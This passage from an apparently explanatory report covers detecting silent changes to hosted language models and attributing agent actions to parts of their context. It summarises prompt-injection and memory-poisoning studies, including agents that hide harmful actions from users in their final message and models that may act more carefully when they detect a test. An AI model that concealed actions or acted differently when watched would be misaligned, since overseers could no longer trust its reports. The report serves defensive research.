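Suppose the two are exactly tied and an update raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of A rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73 percent, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99 percent. If A had already been ahead by a full point, the model would have answered "A" practically every time at these low temperatures, before and after the update. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect with tied prompts and harder to detect with all others.

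Exact ties between scores are common in practice because computers round nearby scores to the same value, though in theory they should almost never happen. Server load can also change which of two close scores is higher. This noise makes output at temperature zero unrepeatable, but it also helps the researchers find border inputs. They send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different answers. They then collect 50 baseline answers for each of five such prompts.

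A later check needs only three new answers per prompt. If an update has broken the ties, each prompt will get the same answer every time. An unchanged 50–50 tie also gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence. All five prompts would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. The statistic actually used is the difference between old and new answer shares, averaged over the five prompts.

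This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Between 73 and 78 percent of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints had at least one border input, depending on how hard the researchers searched.

They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who missed the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

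The method fails when an API hides the start of the model's output, as some APIs do with reasoning. It also needs a very low temperature, which customers can't set on every model. Results can also differ between sellers of the same model. Chauvin and colleagues found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service, but none in nearly 15,000 requests through Amazon's.

### Fingerprints from short answers

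Border inputs differ from model to model, and an update can destroy them. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests to make one fingerprint. It turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares two fingerprints by their energy distance:

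$$D = 2E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are responses from the baseline, $Y$ and $Y'$ are new responses to the same prompt, and $E$ is the average. The distance is large when new responses differ more from the baseline responses than responses within each set differ from each other. The monitor adds up the distances for all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test.

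The monitor makes a new fingerprint every few hours and combines the p-values using e-values, which belong to the same family of methods as the betting test for pass rates, so a shift too small to show up in one fingerprint can still trigger an alarm after many. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed the family, version, serving software or precision of a model they hosted, and the next fingerprint triggered an alarm each time. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly fingerprints. They recorded no false alarms in these trials, but they don't report an AUC or a long-run false-alarm rate, so their method can't be ranked against the others. Every comparison uses the first fingerprint as its baseline. This may be a weakness, because if that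 fingerprint is unusual, all the later ones will seem to have changed.

Tests on current models are rarer. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with a method close to the A-or-B example. They asked each model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, collected 50 answers to each of five prompts, and compared the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt. Their chi-squared statistic works with any number of options, and with two it equals $z^2$, which is 13.3 in the example.

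They combine the five p-values so that one very small value can dominate. If the example's p-value of 0.00026 came from one prompt and the other four prompts showed no difference, the combined p-value would be about 0.0013. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5 percent of verdicts were correct, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, the audits were meant to catch resellers who secretly substitute another model, and a substitution is easier to detect than a small update.

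### What an alarm leaves open

Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. Adding a persona or using a longer context made GPT-6 Sol fail every audit. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, often caused failures in some models, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of the time. A failed audit can therefore result from a change to the weights, the instructions or the serving settings.

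Hardware can also change how a hosted model behaves. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and it had switched to another hardware supplier. A month earlier, nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 on DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while the same model was completely stable on the service of its developer, Moonshot. When an endpoint varies that much all the time, an alarm is weak evidence that something changed on a particular day.

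If several companies host the same open-weight model and only one starts to give different answers, that host probably changed something. A customer can also send the same prompts to a model that they know hasn't changed, such as an open-weight model on their own machine. If that model's answers shift as well, the fault is probably in the customer's testing code.

Detecting a change doesn't show whether it made an agent worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability survey was probably just a new way of converting tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same. A provider could also make a model stop sooner, and a test that checks only the first token might miss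 it.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could also defeat these tests. Repeated requests containing only "x" are easy to recognise, and the provider could answer them with the old model. Or it could send only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues tested a mix with 20 percent of answers from a quantised model and the rest from the original, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on resellers, warns that passing it doesn't prove the seller is serving the right model.

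Ordinary product decisions can also interfere with testing. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made one-token tests of those models impossible on OpenRouter.

### Attestation needs the provider's help

Remote attestation would let customers check the software itself instead of guessing from its answers whether it has changed. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the software loads, the hardware calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a key tied to the chip. The customer verifies the signature and compares the digest with the expected value.

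If the model is secret, the customer can't work out the expected digest. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the customer can confirm only that "something with this digest is running". That is nearly enough for detecting changes, however. If the digest is the same on Monday and Friday, the parts it covers haven't changed, even if the customer doesn't know what they contain.

A digest taken at launch doesn't cover files that the system loads later, so the weights, system prompt and filters may need to be measured separately. The customer also needs proof that the measured machine is the one answering. A new digest would show that a file had changed, but not how the change affected an agent.

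Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protected mode reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent on well-configured systems and by 30 to 40 percent with standard serving software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and didn't measure how long attestation itself takes. Cai and colleagues independently measured a loss of about 3 percent on an older chip under heavy load.

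The main obstacle is that providers have to offer it. *Agentic Witnessing* (April 2026) still described protected versions of frontier models as something providers would probably introduce soon. It also notes that the hardware remains vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing and power use.

Imamura proposes also running audits inside the protected hardware and tying the results to the digest. Customers could then learn something about a secret model without seeing its weights. His prototype only ran a security scanner on Python code. He also warns that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones.

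## How does text in the context change what an agent does?

An agent could start behaving differently because it was reading different text, even if its provider could prove that the model and servers hadn't changed. The size of this effect varies widely. In tests of one 2026 model, instructions planted by attackers worked in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts in one setting and in more than half in another. Splitting a request over several messages lowered older models' scores by 39 percent on average. A folder's name can also affect the code an agent writes.

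### How a sentence shifts the odds

The model receives all the parts of its context as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the user's request more weight than a stranger's email. But this priority is only a learned tendency. Nothing in the model's calculation prevents a sentence in an email from changing the probabilities of the next token.

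Take the support agent from Hydari and Iqbal's example, which escalates a refund case about 20 percent of the time. Suppose the customer's message contains a sentence that raises the score for escalating by $\delta$ and leaves the other scores alone. At a temperature of 1, the odds change like this:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of escalating without the sentence and $P'$ is the probability with it. If $\delta$ is 1.5, the odds become about 4.5 times as large, and the probability rises from 20 to 53 percent. The agent still doesn't escalate in almost half the runs. If the probability started at 0.1 percent, the same $\delta$ would raise it only to about 0.45 percent, which would be very hard to notice.

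### Instructions from outsiders

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in prompt injection with several AI labs and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so real-world attackers would usually do worse.

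In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final message. The success rates therefore understate how often the planted text changed the agents' behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, so an operator who read only the final messages would miss many of the harmful actions.

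Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on that model again at least half the time, but they often failed even with the same text.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the measured rate depends on the test. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection safeguards | With them |
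|---|---|---|
| 1,804 attacks known to work on many models | 0.1% | not reported |
| Desktop tasks, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser tasks, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding tasks, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding tasks, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The safeguards inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, they also block tool calls that look dangerous. The two coding attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios that the test used, so their success rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use.

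The planted text and a switch of model both contributed to the high coding rates. In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's filters sent about 64 percent of requests to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against a response from that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. If an operator replayed such a case and Fable happened to answer, the planted text might seem harmless.

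Other companies' models also remain vulnerable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks through chat, but on 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in material that an agent processes.

Attack success rates are hard to compare over time because the tests change too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card reports 4.8 percent for the same model, after the benchmark gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured 8.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, or 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. That test used different attacks from the one in the table, so the difference between 8.0 and 2.64 percent isn't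 a reliable measure of progress.

### False memories

A planted instruction normally disappears from the context when the session ends. It can survive if the agent has long-term memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two equations:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

At the start of session $t$, the memory system uses the request $x_t$ to search the store $M_{t-1}$ and adds the result $c_t$ to the context. After the session, it updates the store from the session's record $\tau_t$, which includes everything the tools returned. An email from the first session can therefore affect the fifth through the store.

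In one example, an email falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. If a memory system saves the statement as a user preference, the agent might leak every later invoice too. Saving the statement can also remove the evidence that it came from a stranger.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways for such text to return. In persistence, the memory system retrieves the original entry. In propagation, the agent has acted on the false entry and the system has saved a record of that action as a new entry, so deleting the original isn't enough. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible.

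A false memory mostly affects related tasks. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the whole process, from planting a memory to changing a later response. When the later request was closely related to the planted memory, the attack changed the model's answers in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of cases, depending on the model, and its actions as an agent in 3.0 to 66.0 percent. On distant requests, the rates were at most 1 percent for answers and 5 percent for actions. Retrieval explains much of this difference. In the agent tests, the false memory was retrieved for 94 to 98 percent of related requests and 13 to 18 percent of distant ones.

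The attack also worked on consumer products, planting the intended false memory in 24 of 25 trials on both ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models often worked the false information into a response that otherwise did what the user asked, so the user had little reason to be suspicious.

A stored memory can also have no visible effect for a long time. In tests of older models, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that the system stored about 99 percent of malicious entries. These entries almost never changed the answer when the system retrieved only three memories at a time, but attacks were more successful when it retrieved up to ten. If a provider increased this number, an old entry could start to affect answers, and the agent's behaviour would seem to change suddenly.

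An outdated preference, like the diet described earlier, reaches the context in the same way as a malicious memory and can also cause trouble.

### Long conversations and lost history

The model's own earlier answers are also part of its context and can mislead it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In a maths problem about making snowballs, for example, the user first asked how long the job would take and only later gave the speed, the target and the rate of melting.

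"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39 percent lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instructions hadn't removed important information.

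Laban and Hayashi ran each case ten times and separated ability from consistency:

$$A = P_{90}(S) \qquad U = P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of scores for one instruction, and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are its 90th and 10th percentiles. The models' best-case score $A$ fell by 16 percent, while the spread $U$ rose by 112 percent, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. In these tests, changing how the context was built up mostly made the models less predictable. An operator could easily have attributed the scattered results to sampling noise, but even at temperature zero the spread was around 30 points.

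The researchers attribute the losses partly to the models' tendency to propose a complete answer before they had all the facts, then rely too much on that answer when new facts arrived. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, but the model scored 93.0 percent when it got the full instruction at the start. The old guesses were still in the context, which may be why the recovery was only partial.

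Researchers still disagree about why models do worse when a request is split across several messages. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misjudge what the user wants and haven't become less capable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to perform 92 to 100 percent as well on split requests as on complete ones. They write that even frontier models still had the problem.

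In long sessions, compaction can also remove text the agent needs. The model usually writes the summary, so what the summary keeps is partly a matter of chance. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of preserving the instruction "don't delete anything until I say so", the instruction has only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds of compaction. A summary can also drop an instruction's condition, turning "delete these after I approve" into "delete these".

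Compaction can remove history from the context, and so can a bug, such as the one in Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. In either case, the operator has to compare the context with an earlier log, because the problem is missing text, which a search of the current context won't find.

### Instructions the user can't see

Providers often change the hidden system prompt when they release a model. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Under one prompt, the model must write reports without bullet points unless the user asks for a list, while under the other it may use lists wherever they make things clearer. A user who noticed a change in formatting after the release couldn't tell whether the new weights or the new prompt had caused it.

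The effect of a system prompt also depends on what a team measures. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its app's prompt improved Fable 5.1's handling of harmful requests overall. But in long conversations about election misuse, the model responded appropriately 90 percent of the time without the prompt and 88 percent with it, a difference within the margin of error.

Grok had two public failures in 2025 that xAI attributed to the chatbot's instructions. In May, the bot that answers posts on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation in the early hours of May 14. The new text directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

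Grok's extremist posts in July came from a combination of hidden instructions and users' posts. According to xAI's apology, an update had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, including instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Some of the posts it answered were extremist, and Grok imitated them. The same instructions would have done less damage in reply to a friendly post, so Grok's behaviour varied from reply to reply even though its hidden instructions stayed the same.

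### File paths and wording

A harness often adds the operating system and working folder to the model's context. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt didn't name a provider. The agent chose Azure, but the computer's user name was `azureuser`, which appeared in every file path and error message. The testers couldn't tell whether the agent preferred Azure or was influenced by the user name.

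They also saw agents skip login checks and simplify error handling when a folder name contained words such as "test" or "poc", short for "proof of concept". Given the same prompt, one model wrote its program in Python on Linux but used .NET, Microsoft's software platform, on Windows. These observations come from the company's own tests, and the post doesn't give rates. Microsoft expects such details to matter most when the request is vague, because a specific request usually overrides them. It recommends running tests from folders with neutral names.

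Small changes to the request can also change an agent's answer. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) altered questions without changing the correct answer. They either reworded a question or changed its presentation, for example by reordering sentences, adding bullet points or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Across 68 combinations of model, task and agent design, rewording changed the agent's final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes of similar size.

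This gap may not hold for stronger agents. Most of the models were small or old. The gap was 11.10 points without the Qwen models, and only about 1 point on a larger Qwen model held out of the original analysis. A small model wrote the rewordings, and some may have changed the question's meaning. When a second model rechecked a sample of the grading decisions, rewording had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations.

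They found that in the larger Qwen model, rewording usually left the first action unchanged, and the agent's reasoning began to drift from the original only at the second step. Some of that drift may be the model repeating the new wording. An operator who compared only the first actions of two runs could wrongly conclude that the new text had made no difference.

### Signs that point to the context

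If an operator copies a suspicious web page into a new session and the agent misbehaves again, the cause may be the page or other text carried over from the old session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) examined Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. A false entry in that memory would affect the agent whether or not the operator copied the page.

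A few clean replays don't show that a piece of text is harmless, or that removing it stopped the behaviour. If planted text works 5 percent of the time, ten runs with the text in place will all come out clean about 60 percent of the time. Showing that removal helped takes many runs with the text and many without it. Even if the text did cause the behaviour, removing it can fail to stop the behaviour if the memory system has saved copies elsewhere.

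Context effects often reach only some users or tasks. A false memory belongs to one account and mostly affects related requests. New weights reach everyone who uses the model, though a provider may release them to a few customers first, and an update can make a model worse at some tasks and better at others. Hidden instructions can also reach everyone at once. During those 16 hours in July, Grok used the same altered prompt for every reply on X, which looked to users much like a new model.

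Another sign of planted text is that the behaviour persists within a session and stops when the user starts a new one, because the text stays in the history and can influence every later step. A switch to another model can persist in the same way, as it does when Claude's apps move a conversation from Fable to Opus. Sampling noise can also affect a whole session, because early random choices stay in the history too. In Laban and Hayashi's simulations, conversations built from the same instruction could end about 50 points apart without any planted text.

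## How can one show that a piece of context caused an action?

An operator can show that a document caused an action by running the agent many times with the document and many times without it, while keeping everything else the same. The document's effect is the difference in how often the agent takes the action. This comparison can understate the effect if the agent's own notes still contain the document's message, or if a second document prompts the same action. Asking the agent why it acted is quicker but gives much weaker evidence.

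### The effect of one document

$$\text{effect}(s) = P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $C$ is the full context and $C \setminus s$ is the same context without part $s$. The weights, the serving settings and the state of the outside world must be the same in both terms.

Suppose the email assistant forwarded a contract after opening a suspicious invoice. The operator replays the case 20 times with the invoice, and the assistant forwards the contract in nine runs. In 20 replays without the invoice it never does. The estimated effect is 45 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 to 66. If the invoice made no difference, the nine forwards would fall at random among the 40 runs. The chance that all nine would fall in the runs with the invoice is:

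$$\binom{20}{9} \Big/ \binom{40}{9} \approx 0.0006$$

Fisher's exact test also counts the equally unlikely opposite result, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

One replay with the invoice and one without would have proved little. At these rates, the assistant doesn't forward the contract in 55 percent of replays with the invoice. If the invoice were harmless and the assistant forwarded the contract in 30 percent of runs anyway, a single pair of replays would still show a forward with the invoice and none without it 21 percent of the time. The original incident shouldn't count as one of the replays, since the operator is investigating this case only because the assistant misbehaved.

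A higher rate also doesn't show what caused a particular incident. If the assistant had forwarded the contract in three of the 20 runs without the invoice, roughly a third of the forwards in the runs with it would have happened anyway. No number of replays could show whether the original forward was one of them.

The operator has to define the action before counting how often it occurs. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that the parts of a history that explain the choice of tool can differ from those that explain where an identifier came from. The user's request may explain why the assistant sent an email, while the invoice explains why it went to that address.

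### Replaying from a recorded context

To replay the original model call, the operator needs its exact text, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved memories. The operator sends it to the same model snapshot with the same settings, alternating runs with and without the suspect text.

The simplest replay test stops after one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before that decision fixed and changes only what the model sees when making it, because later steps in a full rerun can diverge for unrelated reasons. Each replay takes one model call, but the test can't show an effect that builds up over several steps.

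To let the agent continue, the operator also has to restore its environment, as in a regression test, and a tool may return something different the second time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how faithful such restorations are. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and used a fixed program instead of a model to choose the actions. They then restored each state several times with the same random seed as the live run. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in nine states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent and in 20 when it was 20 percent.

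The saved states didn't include the current position in the random number sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the live run. They recommend replaying some unedited cases and comparing them with the live runs before drawing conclusions from edited ones. The final score was the same in every condition, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. The test didn't involve a model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a real agent's behaviour. The operator in the invoice example doesn't need identical replays, provided random tool failures are equally likely with and without the invoice.

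The step where the replay starts matters more. Suppose the assistant read the invoice at step 3, wrote a plan based on it at step 4 and forwarded the contract at step 9. If the operator removes the invoice only at step 9, the plan is still in the context and may be enough to make the assistant forward the contract. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a defence against prompt injection. When the defence cleaned only the injected text, 1.75 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.29 percent when it also blanked out the agent's later reasoning.

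Restarting before step 3 measures the invoice's total effect, while removing it at step 9 measures only its remaining direct effect. The agent may also have changed its environment in the meantime, and editing the context alone would leave any damage in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each started from a correct copy of the program, and 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.

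### Removing or swapping one part at a time

An operator with no particular suspect can remove each part of the context in turn. With 30 parts and 20 replays each, plus 20 of the full context, this takes 620 runs. If the model's log probabilities are available, one call per part can replace the 20. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives the score for each part as:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{\log P(y \mid C) - \log P(y \mid C \setminus s)}{|y|}$$

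Here $y$ is the recorded text of the action and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The model only calculates how likely the recorded text was, without generating anything new.

The score uses logarithms, so it measures ratios. A passage that raises an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 percent gets the same score as one that raises it from 10 to 100 percent. The score also applies to only one exact wording of the action, although the assistant could forward the same contract with many different covering notes.

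Deleting text shortens the context and can remove something the task needs, such as an invoice the user asked about. It is often better to replace the invoice with a harmless one of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list this kind of placebo among four ways to edit a history. The other three are repairing an earlier error, inserting an error where there was none, and keeping the words but changing who seems to have written them.

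Such edits can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues presented identical wrong claims to models, either as the models' own thoughts or as messages from a user, tool or memory. Changing the apparent source raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite an experiment by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues in which agents played 80 rounds of a game that allowed them to cooperate. Replacing the record of 78 rounds with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9 to 97.4 percent.

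### When two passages work together

Removing one part of the context at a time can completely fail to show what caused an action. Suppose two emails, A and B, both ask the assistant to send contracts to the same address. The table compares a case where either email is enough with one where the assistant sends the contracts only if it has read both.

| Emails in the context | Forwards if either is enough | Forwards if both are needed |
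|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 45% |
| Only A | 45% | 0% |
| Only B | 45% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If either email is enough to cause the action, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the full 45-point effect, so each seems to account for all of it and their combined effect appears to be 90 points. An attacker can exploit this. Kim and colleagues warn that spreading an instruction over several passages could weaken the signal from each.

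The Shapley value can divide the credit by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Each email gets 22.5 points whether either one is enough or both are needed. The operator can tell these cases apart by removing one email, which has no effect if either is enough and an effect of 45 points if both are needed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the steps of an agent's run. It also resamples a step many times without changing anything, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the method has so far been validated only on two artificial systems whose true causes were known.

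Exact Shapley values require every combination of parts, which is 1,024 combinations for ten parts. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper approach based on random removals. The method has four steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, so that each sentence stays in about half the time.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to produce its original response from what is left.
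4. Repeat this, then fit a simple model that predicts the probability from the sentences present.

The simple model is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original response, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. If $b$ is −5 and a planted sentence has a score of 5, adding it raises the probability from 0.7 percent to 50 percent. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most scores to zero. This keeps the number of trials low because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 trials, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

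Random removal would also detect the two emails that are each enough to cause the action, because both are missing in about a quarter of the trials. It wouldn't show how they combine, since the simple model gives A and B the same scores in both columns of the table. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on small models that answered questions and summarised news, not on agents. *TracLLM* (2025) uses context tracing to investigate attacks after they happen, and tests it by planting malicious text so that the true cause of each wrong answer is known.

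### Hiding the user's request

Another test removes the user's request and leaves the suspect text in place. If the agent still takes the same action, something it read probably caused it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a defence that runs alongside the agent. It gives a second copy of the model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." It records the tool calls this copy makes and stops the run if the real agent proposes a similar one.

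Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. With GPT-4o, it raised false alarms on 9.28 percent of harmless tasks. In all nine false alarms, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues call these cases real security risks, but for diagnosis they are errors, because the user wanted the agent to obey the text.

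They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 73 percent worked through what the agent told the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase, which MELON can't detect because it compares only tool calls. In another 15 percent, the real agent reused information it already had, while the copy made a new call to fetch it, so the calls didn't match.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text. It rewrites commands as neutral descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The model then chooses its next step again, with its earlier actions held fixed. If it no longer proposes the same tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original call. Small differences in wording between the two calls don't count, and another model judges unclear cases.

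CausalArmor removes parts of the context one at a time, but only when the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message. If a tool result supports the action more strongly than the user's request does, the software cleans that result and the agent decides again. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, measures this support because many commercial APIs don't return the necessary probabilities.

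The table shows results without and with each defence.

| Defence and agent model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | about twice the API cost |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 32 seconds per task instead of 11 |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 41 seconds per task instead of 14 |
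| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0% | 38% more time |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests used different attacks and CausalArmor's row comes from a harder benchmark. Attack success rates also rise sharply when attackers adapt. He et al. let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker succeeded in 82 percent of cases against MELON and 6.6 percent against AttriGuard, their own system.

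These figures measure how well the methods block attacks, but a defence can stop a harmful call and still identify the wrong passage as the cause. CausalArmor's scores also measure influence on Gemma, so they can't show whether an update made the agent's own model easier to influence.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the action is weaker evidence than one that does. The model may detect the test from an old date or a mail tool that never confirms delivery, and behave more carefully. If it then refuses to forward the contract whether or not the invoice is present, the invoice will appear to have had no effect. Realistic tool responses reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

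### Finding the step that made a team of agents fail

When several agents work together, developers often ask a language model to read the log and name the agent and step that caused a failure. Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well this works on failures that people have labelled. It defines the cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first methods found the right step in only 25.5 percent of cases in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent in the other.

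Later methods did better. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures created by replaying runs and inserting faults. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) first narrows the search to a stretch of the log and then looks for the step, which improved step accuracy by up to 24.27 percent over earlier methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but still finds that methods are much better at identifying the agent than the step.

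High scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif studied failures of customer-service agents and found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these agents had given up while the goal was still within reach, and by convention the point where they stopped was labelled decisive. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

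*Who&When Pro* avoids human labels by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, which produced 12,326 failures whose faulty step is known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that the insertion left traces. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step separately. It found the error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56 to 59 percent. In 310 of those runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the error.

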